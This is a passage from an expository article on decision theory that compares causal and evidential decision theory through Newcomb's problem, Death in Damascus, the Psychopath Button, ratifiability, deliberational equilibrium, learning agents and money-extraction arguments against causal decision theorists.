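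Neal thinks it would be bizarre for the copy not to care about the real participant, since their thoughts are nearly the same and the copy can never be sure that it is not real. He adds that people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" in this narrow sense would have no reason to care about their own future. But most people care about their future selves because they expect to become them, and the copy will not become the real participant. Neal himself also stipulates that participants have no interest in what other participants receive. Still, the copy needs to care only a little for one-boxing to be better. If $s$ is 1/2 and the copy values each of the real participant's dollars at a fraction $c$ of the value of its own, one-boxing is better whenever $c$ is above 0.001.

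### Several simulations

A predictor whose simulations are imperfect might run three and follow the majority. Neal shows that the agent should then leave its choice very slightly to chance. Suppose the real participant and each copy independently take one box with probability $p$. The predictor fills the box if at least two copies take one box, which has probability $3p^2(1-p) + p^3$, so the expected payoff is

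$$1{,}000{,}000\,\big(3p^2 - 2p^3\big) + 1{,}000\,(1 - p)$$

This is highest at $p \approx 0.99983$, where it is eight cents more than the million from always one-boxing.

The same figure comes out when we consider a single agent's choice. It has a 1/4 chance of being real, in which case one-boxing costs $1,000. It has a 3/4 chance of being a copy, in which case its choice matters only if the other two copies disagree, with probability $2p(1-p)$. The gain and the loss are equal when

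$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 2p(1-p) \times 1{,}000{,}000 = \tfrac{1}{4} \times 1{,}000$$

which gives the same $p$. If the agent were sure that the others would take one box, its own choice could not change the majority, so it would prefer both boxes. Neal uses this to reject the idea that the agent and its copies are really one person who must make one choice.

### Doubt about the theory instead of the world

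An agent can use all the calculations above while being certain that CDT is correct. It is unsure only about how the predictor works, which evidence could settle. An agent that knows exactly how the predictor works may still be unsure whether to follow CDT or EDT, and observing the boxes would not help it decide.

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist’s Wager*, argue that such an agent should hedge. One way to do so, which William MacAskill proposed in 2016, is to calculate how good each act is according to each theory and average the results, weighted by the agent's credence in the theories. Let $e$ be the agent's credence in EDT, with the rest in CDT, and let $r$ now be the predictor's accuracy. One-boxing is better by $1{,}000{,}000\,(2r-1) - 1{,}000$ according to EDT and worse by 1,000 according to CDT, so the average difference is

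$$1{,}000{,}000\,e(2r-1) - 1{,}000$$

This is the formula for an agent who suspects a link, with $e$ in place of $q$. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a credence of just over 0.1% in EDT is enough for the agent to one-box.

MacAskill and colleagues support hedging with cases in which only one theory favours either act over the other. Suppose the transparent box holds $980,000 and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Both acts are then worth $990,000 according to EDT, but two-boxing is better by $980,000 according to CDT. Even someone with 90% credence in EDT should apparently take both boxes. If the transparent box is empty, CDT is indifferent and EDT favours one-boxing by $980,000, so someone with 90% credence in CDT should take one. An agent who followed whichever theory was correct would have a reason for only one of these choices.

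In another of their cases, the transparent box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease and the opaque box may hold ten. For $5, the agent can buy a book from the future that proves which decision theory is correct. Under each theory, the $5 is wasted, since the agent could follow that theory without the book. Yet when lives are at stake, it seems reckless for an agent who doesn't know which theory is correct to refuse to spend $5.

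If the predictor is right 99% of the time, EDT favours one-boxing by 8.8 lives and CDT favours two-boxing by one life, so the agent needs a credence of about 10% in EDT to take one box. MacAskill and colleagues point out that the universe may contain many similar people facing similar choices. Under EDT, the agent's choice is also evidence about theirs. If 99 others were certain to choose as the agent does, EDT would favour one-boxing by 880 lives. CDT would still favour two-boxing by one life, because the agent cannot influence the others, so the credence needed in EDT would fall to about 0.1%. They conclude that an altruistic agent should usually act as EDT recommends even if it thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct.

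Some evidence suggests that people's choices are sensitive to these stakes. In a study by MacAskill and colleagues, people were more likely to take one box when EDT had more at stake than CDT. But hedging does not seem to explain the choices of the most committed one-boxers. In a 2012 survey of readers of the forum Less Wrong, 61% took one box and 7% took both. The person who posted about theists and undergraduates suspected that these readers were allowing for doubt about decision theory, and tested this with an informal poll, but most respondents were at least 99% confident in one-boxing.

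A convinced causal theorist can reject the wager by denying that a rational agent should hedge between theories. MacAskill and colleagues do not claim to have settled this. Hedging also requires a common scale for the two theories. Both express their values in dollars or lives, but EDT counts good news and CDT counts only effects. At 99% accuracy, EDT favors one-boxing by $979,000, but an agent that thinks only effects matter may not accept that this much good news outweighs a certain gain of $1,000. The same agent cannot dismiss a 0.2% credence that its choice fills the box in this way, because the million dollars would then be an effect of its choice.

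## Choices that look worse once the agent expects to make them

In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends two-boxing whatever the agent expects to do. In other predictor problems, the best act depends on what the predictor forecast, and the agent's leanings are evidence about that forecast. CDT can then recommend an act at first but stop recommending it once the agent expects to do it.

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives an example with three boxes, of which the agent may take one. The transparent box holds £100. The contents of the red and green boxes depend on which box an excellent predictor expected the agent to take:

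| | Forecast: red | Forecast: green | Forecast: transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If the agent thinks the three forecasts equally likely, red is best, with an expected payoff of about £103 against £100 for each of the others. But an agent that is about to take red should think the predictor forecast red, in which case green pays £10 more. Once it expects to take green, the transparent box looks best. If it then expects to take the transparent box, it should think every box holds £100, so it has no reason to change its mind again.

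### Death in Damascus

Sometimes there is no such resting place. Gibbard and Harper adapted an old story in which a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says it is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that their appointment was always in Aleppo. In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death works from an appointment book that lists where people will be, based on reliable predictions made weeks earlier. The man dies if and only if the book names the city he is in.

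Let $x$ be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo, and let $r$ be the accuracy of the book. The chance that Death is waiting in Aleppo is then

$$d = rx + (1-r)(1-x)$$

If surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0, Aleppo has an expected utility of $10(1-d)$ and Damascus has $10d$. The difference is

$$EU(\text{Aleppo}) - EU(\text{Damascus}) = 10\,(2r-1)(1-2x)$$

Suppose the book is right 90% of the time. If the man is 20% confident of going to Aleppo, $d$ is 0.26, so Aleppo is worth 7.4 and Damascus 2.6. If he is 80% confident, Aleppo is worth 2.6 and Damascus 7.4. Each city looks worse as he becomes more confident of going there, and the two are worth the same only when $x$ is 1/2.

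In 1984 Reed Richter used asymmetric versions of such cases to argue against CDT. Suppose the journey costs the man 1 unit of utility. The two cities are then equally good when

$$8(1-2x) = 1$$

so he is balanced when his credence in going to Aleppo is about 0.44. If the journey cost more than 8, staying would be better whatever he expected to do, and the instability would disappear. The book could also be better at foreseeing visits to one city. If it correctly lists 90% of the people who will be in Aleppo but only 70% of those who will be in Damascus, the balance is at $x = 1/3$.

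EDT is stable here because it evaluates each act with the credences the man would have if he did it. At the original 90% accuracy, each city is worth 1, so any cost of travel is a reason to stay. Under functional decision theory, which evaluates the agent's way of deciding instead of a single act, he should also stay if travel is costly.

### The Psychopath Button

The man in Damascus has no obviously right choice, but *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005, published in 2007) describes a case that seems to have one. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would much prefer a world without them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would rather live with psychopaths than die.

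Let a world without psychopaths be worth 10 to Paul, dying −90, and not pressing 0. If $c$ is his credence that he is a psychopath, pressing is worth

$$10(1-c) - 90c = 10 - 100c$$

so CDT recommends pressing while $c$ is below 0.1. Now suppose that this credence would be 0.95 if he learned that he was going to press and 0.01 if he learned that he was not. If $y$ is his credence that he will press, then

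$$c = 0.95y + 0.01(1-y) = 0.01 + 0.94y$$

and pressing is worth $9 - 94y$. This is positive if $y$ is below about 0.096. A Paul who thinks he will almost certainly leave the button alone therefore has reason to press it, and a Paul who expects to press it has reason not to.

Egan's argument against CDT has four premises:

1. It is irrational to choose the option that one confidently expects to cause the worse outcome, unless the possible gain is large enough to justify the risk.
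2. Paul confidently expects that pressing would cause the worse outcome.
3. CDT tells Paul to press.
4. The correct theory of rational choice never endorses an irrational act.

With these utilities, the exception in premise 1 does not apply, because a gain of 10 is not worth a 95% chance of losing 90. Few people would deny premise 4. But premises 2 and 3 are not true at the same time if we go by Paul's present credences. As long as CDT tells him to press, he thinks he is probably not a psychopath and expects pressing to turn out well.

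Egan's argument is more convincing if we read premise 2 as a claim about what Paul would expect if he were going to press. Premise 1 then rules out any act that the agent would expect to cause a worse outcome than the alternative if it learned that it was about to do it. Causal theorists cannot dismiss this principle as a repeat of EDT's mistake, because it gives their answer to Newcomb's problem, where an agent who is sure of two-boxing still expects two-boxing to cause the better outcome. The principle also permits smoking in the gene case. Egan accepts CDT's advice about smoking and thinks that EDT fails there, so he rejects both theories, but he offers no replacement for CDT ("I wish that I had another theory to offer in its place").

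His other main example is less clear. Mary is a good shot and is considering whether to shoot her rival Alfred, but most people who attempt murder have a brain lesion that also ruins their aim. Hitting is worth 10 to her, missing −10 and not shooting 0. At first she thinks she would probably hit, but once she expects to shoot, she no longer thinks so, because shooting would suggest that she has the lesion. Egan reports that some people do not find shooting clearly irrational, while almost everyone thinks Paul should not press the button.

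### Does a deliberating agent have credences about its own choice?

The calculations above use $x$ and $y$, the agents' credences about what they themselves will do. Isaac Levi denied that agents have such credences while they are still making up their minds, because he held that deliberation crowds out prediction. On his view, EDT lacks the conditional credences it needs, since $\mathrm{Cr}(S \mid A)$ is defined by dividing by $\mathrm{Cr}(A)$. Levi also rejected James Joyce's version of CDT, which allows credences about one's own acts, and thought that discussions of Newcomb's problem rested on the same mistake.

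One reason for doubt is that we cannot measure these credences in the usual way. If someone is willing to take either side of a bet that stakes $a$ on an event and $b$ against it, their credence in the event should be $a/(a+b)$. But a bet that pays Paul for leaving the button alone gives him a new reason to do so, so we could not infer from his willingness to accept it what credence in pressing he had before the offer.

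Joyce replied in 2002 that this is only a measurement problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it is in, even though the liquid already had a temperature. Joyce also pointed out that CDT does not need credences about acts, since it weights outcomes by causal probabilities. In 2007 he added that agents who regard themselves as free need not match their beliefs about their own acts to their past record, because deciding gives them new evidence about what they will do.

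Joyce's reply seems right about what CDT needs. The instability would remain even if Levi were right. A man who notices that he is saddling a camel for Aleppo has evidence about the appointment book, even if he has no particular credence about where he will end up. Levi's view is a more serious threat to theories that tell agents to adjust their credences about their acts until those credences reach equilibrium.

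### Acting on the credences of the moment

Egan takes CDT to tell agents to keep their initial views about what causes what fixed. An agent who did this would evaluate the options once and act, so Paul would press if he initially thought it unlikely enough that he would. The rule is simple, and it gives definite advice even when further deliberation would keep reversing the agent's preference. But if Paul notices that he is about to press, he has new evidence about whether the button will kill him, and it is hard to see why he should ignore it.

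In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) answers that CDT never required this. Agents should use their *current* credences, so CDT's advice changes as they deliberate, and each piece of advice is right for the credences they have at the time. Mary should shoot while she thinks she lacks the lesion, but refrain once she realizes that she is about to shoot and so probably has it.

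On this account, the intuition that Mary should refrain comes from following her deliberation for only one step. If she took another step, she would see that if she is going to refrain, she probably does not have the lesion, and shooting would look better again. Armendt sees no reason to treat her view after one step as final.

This answers the objection that CDT tells agents to do what they currently expect to turn out badly. But it makes the advice depend on when the agent happens to stop deliberating. Suppose Paul acts at once, with a credence of 0.05 in pressing. Pressing is then worth 4.3, so he presses, and as soon as he sees himself do it, he is 95% sure he will die. He would have foreseen this if he had thought for a few more seconds. Armendt agrees that people often have good reason to deliberate longer, but he argues that rationality cannot always require it, because deliberation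 takes time and can have drawbacks.

### Choosing only what is ratifiable

Richard Jeffrey added a requirement to EDT that decisions be *ratifiable*, so that it would recommend two-boxing. A decision is ratifiable if the act it selects still has the highest expected utility according to the credences the agent would have after finally deciding on it. An agent that has decided on one box, but has not yet taken it, should think that taking both would bring an extra $1,000, so only two-boxing is ratifiable. Jeffrey later conceded that this requirement does not make EDT agree with CDT in every case, and Joyce argued that the reason for requiring ratifiability is itself causal.

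Jeffrey's definition evaluates a decision by the act it selects, which can mislead if the agent might fail to carry out the decision. For example, deciding to drive home through a flooded stretch of road is a bad decision if the water may swamp the car, even if getting through would be the quickest way home. In the mid-1980s, Paul Weirich and William Harper instead asked whether an option maximizes expected utility, calculated with CDT's formula, on the supposition that the agent *does* it.

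A ratifiability requirement rules out pressing, as Egan says it should be, because pressing is worth −85 on the supposition that Paul presses. But it also rules out leaving the button alone, because pressing is worth 9 on the supposition that he doesn't press. Neither city is ratifiable for the man in Damascus. Harper suggested that he toss a coin. If Death cannot predict how the coin will land, an agent who is sure he will toss it thinks Death equally likely to be in either city and cannot do better by choosing one directly. The man might even have reason to pay for such a coin. But in a version that Weirich had published a year earlier, Death knows when people randomize and then goes wherever they are, so tossing a coin does not help and the man has no ratifiable option.

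A theory that requires ratifiability has to say what to do when no option is ratifiable. One answer is to stop treating ratifiability as a strict requirement. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986) discusses a version of Death in Damascus in which the rational choice is not ratifiable.

With the three boxes, the transparent box is the only ratifiable choice, since an agent who chose it would have no reason to switch. People who take it get £100, while people who take the red box get £120 if the predictor foresaw this. A causal theorist can reply, as with Newcomb's problem, that the people who take red were offered better boxes. Still, it is uncomfortable that the transparent box meets the requirement only because all the boxes are equally good for those who take it.

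### Deliberating to equilibrium

Brian Skyrms proposed in the 1980s that we model deliberation as a series of steps. At each step, the agent calculates the expected utility of its options and revises its credences about what it will do. The revisions *seek the good*, meaning that the agent raises its credence only in acts whose expected utility is higher than what it currently expects to get. An agent is in *equilibrium* when this process would leave its credences unchanged.

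Suppose the man in Damascus revises his credence in going to Aleppo by a multiple $k$ of Aleppo's advantage:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + 8k(1-2x)$$

If he starts at 0.1 and $k$ is 0.05, his credence goes to 0.42, 0.484 and 0.497, and approaches 1/2. If $k$ is 0.1, it overshoots to 0.74, falls to 0.356, rises to 0.586 and eventually settles. If $k$ is 0.125, it swings between 0.1 and 0.9 forever. Armendt notes that continuous revision avoids such swings in this problem, and that revision in steps also settles if the agent makes smaller changes over time.

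With the three boxes, gradual deliberation leads to a different result from the abrupt changes of mind described earlier. The agent settles on a credence of 2/3 in taking red and 1/3 in taking green. Both then have an expected payoff of £110, which is higher than the transparent box's.

Joyce argues that agents should deliberate until they reach equilibrium, because they should use all the relevant evidence they can get without giving anything up, and their own deliberation keeps producing more until then. This explains why Paul should not press immediately, and it adds nothing evidential to CDT's formula. Frank Arntzenius goes further and treats an ideally rational person as always being in equilibrium. On his view, the steps of deliberation only help us see that such a state exists.

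In equilibrium, Paul's credence in pressing is about 0.096, his credence in being a psychopath is 0.1, and both options are worth 0. Joyce holds that he may then pick either, while Arntzenius holds that he should perform a *mixed act*, which amounts to pressing with a probability of about 9.6%. Either way, pressing is sometimes permissible, which is what Egan found absurd. If Paul breaks the tie by pressing, he will again be 95% sure that he is a psychopath.

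In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision, and that EDT violates this principle while standard CDT does not. He therefore counts foreseeable regret against an act and relies on the mixed act to avoid it. But Joyce thinks an act can be rational even if the agent will regret it, and Armendt agrees, since in these problems the agent would regret any definite choice.

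Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that Arntzenius's mixed-act proposal relies on calculating expected utilities incorrectly in many of these cases, and tentatively prefers Joyce's proposal. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both because they think deliberation should end with choosing an option. Even if Paul knows he should be 9.6% confident that he will press, he still doesn't know whether to press.

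In practice, people can rarely work out exactly where the balance lies, especially in asymmetric cases. Armendt suggests that they recognize that deliberation would end in a tie and "just pick". This works well enough in Death in Damascus but is riskier for Paul. If he expected to pick at random, his credence in pressing would be 1/2, and pressing would be worth −38 unless the random method made pressing a weaker sign of psychopathy.

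### Denying that pressing is irrational

Some philosophers reply that Paul's case raises no new problem for causal theorists. Timothy Luke Williamson argues in *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* that the case is no counterexample, given what causal theorists already accept about Newcomb's problem. Ahmed (2010), from the other side of the debate, similarly argues in *Smokers and psychos* that if the familiar Newcomb cases do not refute CDT, Egan's do not either.

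The comparison has some force, because two-boxers have already accepted that an act can be rational even if it is very bad news about the agent's situation, and they have learned to distrust the intuition that such an act is foolish. Joyce suggests that Egan's framing of the cases and people's aversion to losses may explain why refraining seems right. Paul stands to lose nine times as much as he could gain. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, examines how deliberation to equilibrium works for agents who give extra weight to the worst outcomes, as Lara Buchak's theory of risk allows.

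But a two-boxer who expects the opaque box to be empty still thinks two-boxing is better, whereas Paul, once he expects to press, thinks pressing is much worse than not pressing. Someone can therefore accept all of CDT's reasoning about Newcomb's problem and still hesitate to accept its verdict about Paul, as Egan did.

### Changing the rule

J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett have proposed that ratifiability comes in degrees. When there are two options, the degree to which $A$ is ratifiable is

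$$U(A \text{ given } A) - U(B \text{ given } A)$$

Each term is a causal expected utility, calculated with the credences the agent would have if it were going to do $A$. The agent should choose the option with the higher degree.

| | Option | Degree | Option | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One-box | −1,000 | Two-box | 1,000 |
| Psychopath Button | Press | −85 | Don't press | −9 |
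| Death in Damascus | Aleppo | −8 | Damascus | −8 |
| The same, if travel costs 1 | Aleppo | −9 | Damascus | −7 |

Under the rule, an agent should take both boxes, Paul should not press the button, and the man should go to Aleppo only if travel is free. Many people want these answers, and the rule reaches them without counting an act as better or worse for what it indicates about matters that make no difference to the comparison. Abelard Podgorski has also revised CDT, and his theory compares options in pairs, as in a tournament.

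Jack Spencer objects that graded ratifiability can forbid an option that the agent is going to choose and that has better prospects than any other. Suppose a near-perfect predictor has filled two boxes:

| | Forecast: left | Forecast: right |
|---|---|---|
| Take left | £110 | £0 |
| Take right | £100 | £20 |

Left is better by £10 for someone who is going to take the left box, and right is better by £20 for someone who is going to take the right box. The rule therefore recommends right, even to an agent who is certain of taking left and getting £110, and people who follow it get £20.

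In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow argues that a theory that removes instability has to give up the *sure-thing principle*, which orthodox CDT satisfies. Under this principle, if the agent's choice does not influence whether a proposition $E$ is true, and two acts are equally rational on the supposition that $E$ is false, then the agent should rank them as it would on the supposition that $E$ is true.

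Graded ratifiability violates the principle in some cases. Suppose a predictor has usually disconnected the buttons of people it expected to press. The chance that Paul's button works is 5% if he presses and 95% if he does not, and pressing it is as strong a sign of psychopathy as before. If the button does not work, the two acts are equally good. If it does, Paul should not press under the rule. But when he does not know whether it works, pressing has a degree of 0.05 × (−85) = −4.25 and not pressing has 0.95 × (−9) = −8.55, so under the rule he should press. He is treating his choice as evidence that the button is harmless, which is close to the reasoning that causal theorists reject in EDT.

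### Giving up causal decision theory

Other philosophers conclude that CDT is at fault. EDT's recommendations are stable in all these cases. In Paul's case, it values pressing the button at −85 and not pressing at 0, so it recommends not pressing. Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden argued for one-boxing in 2016, although Hedden has since defended a theory that uses counterfactuals and recommends two-boxing.

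The case against CDT is stronger if the agent has a safe alternative. Suppose the man in Damascus could also hide in a temple that Death cannot enter, but surviving there is worth only 4. The expected utilities of Aleppo and Damascus always add up to 10, so at least one of them is worth 5 or more, and CDT never recommends the temple. Yet if the book is right 90% of the time, only one in ten people who choose a city will survive. A causal theorist can say that the man would still have done better in the other city, but the man had no way of knowing that he should go there.

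Someone who rejects CDT need not accept one-boxing. Spencer and Ian Wells reject the principle of causal dominance that two-boxers usually rely on, but still defend two-boxing. They point out that the agent in Newcomb's problem *knows* which act is better in light of all the facts, as the argument about the well-informed friend showed. The man in Damascus knows that such a friend would name one of the two cities, but not which one, and Paul does not know whether a friend would tell him to press.

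This explains why someone might trust causal reasoning about Newcomb's problem and distrust it here. It is not a complete theory, because it doesn't cover cases where the agent cannot tell what the friend would say. Rhys Borchert and Spencer argued in 2024 that solutions to the unstable problems are hard to reconcile with two-boxing. EDT avoids that difficulty, but anyone who adopts it because of Paul's case must also accept its verdict about the gene and smoking, unless the tickle defence works.

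### What learning agents settle on

An agent that learns by trial and error may reach some of the same states without any theory of rational choice. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that keep a running estimate of the reward from each act and increasingly choose the acts with the highest estimates. In these problems, the reward depends on both the act and the agent's *policy*, here the probabilities with which it chooses its acts. In one of the paper's examples, other drivers may cut in front of self-driving cars more often if they know that the cars always drive cautiously.

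Bell and colleagues proved that if such an agent's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, provided that the agent's estimates become accurate and it eventually almost always takes an act with the highest estimate. Every act the agent still takes must then be at least as good as the alternatives, given the policy. If an act were worse, its estimate would eventually be lower, and the agent would stop taking it.

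In one version of Newcomb's problem, if the agent one-boxes with probability $p$, one-boxing brings an average reward of $10p$ and two-boxing brings $10p + 5$. Two-boxing is better by 5 whatever $p$ is, so the only policy the agent can settle on is to always two-box. That policy earns 5 per round, while always one-boxing would earn 10.

This result depends on the predictor knowing the agent's policy but not the outcome of each random choice. If the predictor instead foresaw each act with a fixed high accuracy, one-boxing would usually pay more in the agent's experience, and the agent would learn to one-box. Agents that estimate the value of whole policies instead of acts also behave differently. Earlier studies usually found that they learn the policy with the highest evidential expected utility.

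A ratifiable policy always exists if small changes in policy make only small changes to the rewards, but an agent may be unable to settle on one. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An *ε-greedy* agent usually takes the act with the highest estimate and occasionally explores at random, so once it explores little, it strongly favours one city at any given time and never settles on a policy.

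A *softmax* agent can settle on a mixture, because it chooses each act $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\beta}}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the agent's estimate for the act, and $\beta$ is a temperature; the higher it is, the more random the agent's choices. Bell and colleagues tested this on an asymmetric Death in Damascus in which being caught in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability $a$, Aleppo is worth $10 - 5a$ and Damascus is worth $10a$. The two values are equal at $a = 2/3$, which is both the only ratifiable policy and the best one.

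The simulated agents lowered their temperature to $n^{-\alpha}$ after $n$ rounds. Bell and colleagues counted a run as successful if, after 5,000 rounds, the agent's estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5. An agent that always went to Aleppo would estimate it at 5. They did 20,000 runs for each value of $\alpha$ they tested, and found that agents reliably reached the mixture if they lowered their temperature slowly enough. The success rate had a kink at $\alpha = 0.5$. They examined the values from 0.5 to 0.55 more closely, with 510,000 runs each, and concluded that the kink was real.

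Slow cooling does not always lead an agent to settle on a ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-act problem whose only ratifiable policy is to choose each act a third of the time, but in which an agent close to that policy learns to move away from it. They proved that softmax agents almost surely never settle on it. They suspected the same of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss scores −10, a win scores 1, and the opponent copies the agent's probabilities. In five runs with an ε-greedy agent that explored 1% of the time, the agent kept switching between the three moves, staying with each for longer and longer. They could not prove that this would continue indefinitely.

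The agents were simple and the problems very small, yet learning was often slow. Bell and colleagues suggested that agents might avoid the failures by learning to predict the value of a whole policy, but it was unclear how practical that would be. Later, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) studied agents that plan for the worst case among a set of probability distributions, and reported that they outperform classical learners in the worst case. It uses Newcomb's problem as an example and holds that causal and evidential agents both misrepresent the problem's causal structure.

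## Predictors that win money from causal decision theorists

Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem end up poorer than one-boxers, but they still leave with at least $1,000. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a predictor who takes money from causal decision theorists, even though they could walk away and lose nothing.

### The Adversarial Offer

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one of them or neither. Yesterday she predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to take. The buyer and seller both believe that she is right 75% of the time.

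Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing money. He pays $1 for contents worth an average of 75 cents, so he loses an average of 25 cents. EDT therefore recommends buying nothing.

CDT uses his credences about the prediction, which he can no longer affect. Let these be $p_1$ that she expected him to buy the first box, $p_2$ the second and $p_0$ neither. Then

$$P(\text{money in box 1}) = p_0 + p_2 \qquad\qquad P(\text{money in box 2}) = p_0 + p_1$$

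The two probabilities add to $1 + p_0$, so at least one is 1/2 or more. Whatever his credences, he must value at least one box at $1.50 or more, and buying it looks like a gain of at least 50 cents. For example, if $p_1$ is 0.5, $p_2$ is 0.3 and $p_0$ is 0.2, the second box is worth 0.7 × $3 = $2.10 to him. Once he has bought it, he values it at 75 cents and the other box at $2.25 or more.

The seller can still profit if she predicts which box he will take only 55% of the time, and puts $2.10 instead of $3 in a box when she fills one. He still values one box at $1.05 or more, but the box he takes contains 0.45 × $2.10 = 94.5 cents on average. Many people are predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

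The case against CDT has four premises:

1. The buyer has a single credence in each prediction the seller might have made.
2. If buying a box looks best by his present credences, CDT tells him to buy it.
3. He cannot choose at random without the seller foreseeing or noticing it.
4. A rational agent does not accept an average loss that it could avoid for nothing.

### Resisting the argument

Isaac Levi holds that deliberating agents have no credences about their own acts, but this does not undermine the first premise, because $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ concern what the seller did yesterday. A better reply is that the buyer may have no single set of credences. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an agent that has several probability distributions and judges each act by its lowest expected value on any of them. If each box has only a 25% chance of containing money on some distribution, the lowest expected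 value of each purchase is −25 cents, and the agent declines. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is better by $1,000 on every distribution. But it refuses both of the seller's boxes even though it knows that at least one contains money.

Other causal theorists deny that CDT requires the buyer to act on his first credences. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, holds that an act must maximize expected utility at the time of choice. Buying a box fails this test because the other box then looks better, and declining fails because the seller has then probably filled both boxes. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how his indecision will end, the buyer gains at least 50 cents on average and does better than an evidential agent. If she can foresee it, no choice and no state of indecision is stable. Schwarz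 finds it intuitive that declining is still better than buying, but could also understand someone who thought that no option was required or forbidden. On this view, CDT does not recommend a loss, but it gives a predictable buyer no definite advice.

A coin would also protect the buyer if the seller could not foresee how it would land. But CDT never ranks tossing the coin above buying either box, because the value of the toss is the average of the values of the two purchases. The seller can also watch the buyer and empty both boxes if he takes out a coin. He would then lose the whole dollar by tossing it, so a causal buyer chooses a box directly. Not every agent can be unpredictable, either. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its code, she can work out exactly what it will do. Oesterheld and Conitzer find it unsatisfactory to say that such a program cannot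 follow CDT.

It is a further question whether losing money this way is irrational. Lewis answered the argument from riches by saying that two-boxers never had the chance of a million. This buyer, however, could have kept his dollar, and the seller has an obvious motive for making such offers. A causal theorist can reply that the "average loss" is an average over people who buy, which is the figure EDT uses. Declining is also never the best act, since one of the purchases would always gain $2. But the buyer does not know which purchase that is, and he accepts the seller's estimate of his box as soon as he has paid.

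Another defence, that CDT was never meant for such cases, is awkward for causal theorists because the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which they use to support their theory.

### Paying to avoid one's own choice

The two sides disagree about what "expected" should mean, so Oesterheld and Conitzer add a second case with a certain loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. She has not tried to predict whether the buyer will accept the cancellation, and he cannot commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday.

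On Monday, he treats Tuesday's choice like any other future event. He expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays 20 cents to avoid that. He could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call a set of offers that leads to a sure loss a *Dutch book*, and some of the best-known arguments for maximizing expected utility rely on them.

The problem comes from Tuesday's choice, since an evidential agent who expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay on Monday. Schwarz therefore answers as before that CDT does not recommend buying a box, so it does not recommend both parts of the losing sequence. Someone who knows that he will foolishly buy one anyway has good reason to pay 20 cents to prevent it.

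A causal theorist could also point out that CDT's advice changes over time in Newcomb's problem, where it recommends committing to one-boxing before the prediction but not after it. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this as reasonable, because the agent can no longer influence the opaque box once the prediction is made. But nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer's view changes only because Tuesday's choice is no longer in the future.

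He could avoid the certain loss by following the plan he would have committed to before his first choice. This rule would not help with the original offer, which involves only one choice. It also makes trivial earlier choices matter. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans the agent on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. Under this rule the agent should take one box, but only because its first choice, about the peppermint, came before the scan.

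*Dutch-Booking CDT* gives a more general method for exploiting a difference between an agent's causal and evidential expectations. A bookmaker offers one bet as part of the choice and another immediately afterwards. Suppose an agent thinks the opaque box has a 50% chance of being full as it takes both boxes, but only a 10% chance afterwards. It would pay 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the box is full, then sell the ticket back for 15 cents. An agent that foresaw the second trade might refuse the first. Oesterheld and Conitzer put their extra offer before the choice of boxes for a similar reason.

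In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed blames such losses on the idea that agents have a special view of the acts they are considering. An agent with this view treats the evidence an act provides about things the act does not affect as irrelevant when deciding, but uses the same evidence immediately after acting.

### Dicing with Death

Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) returns to the man in Damascus. A merchant offers to toss a fair coin to decide which city the man goes to. Death can foresee whether the man will accept, but not how the coin will land.

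If surviving is again worth 10 and the merchant's fee is $f$, the coin has an expected utility of $5 - f$. As in the temple case, one of the cities always looks worth at least 5 to a causal agent, so CDT never recommends paying any fee for the coin. If Death is right 90% of the time, each city is worth only 1 under EDT, so EDT recommends paying any fee below 4. People who buy the coin survive five times as often as people who choose a city. In his abstract on PhilPapers, Ahmed compares this to hide-and-seek, where it is better to play against a seeker who can't predict where you will hide.

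The man might also become exactly undecided between the cities, so that something other than reasoning has to settle where he goes. In Schwarz's *Dicing with death*, a blog post about the case, the average results depend on what a near-perfect Death can foresee:

| Death can foresee | Undecided causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − *f* |
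| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 − *f* |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

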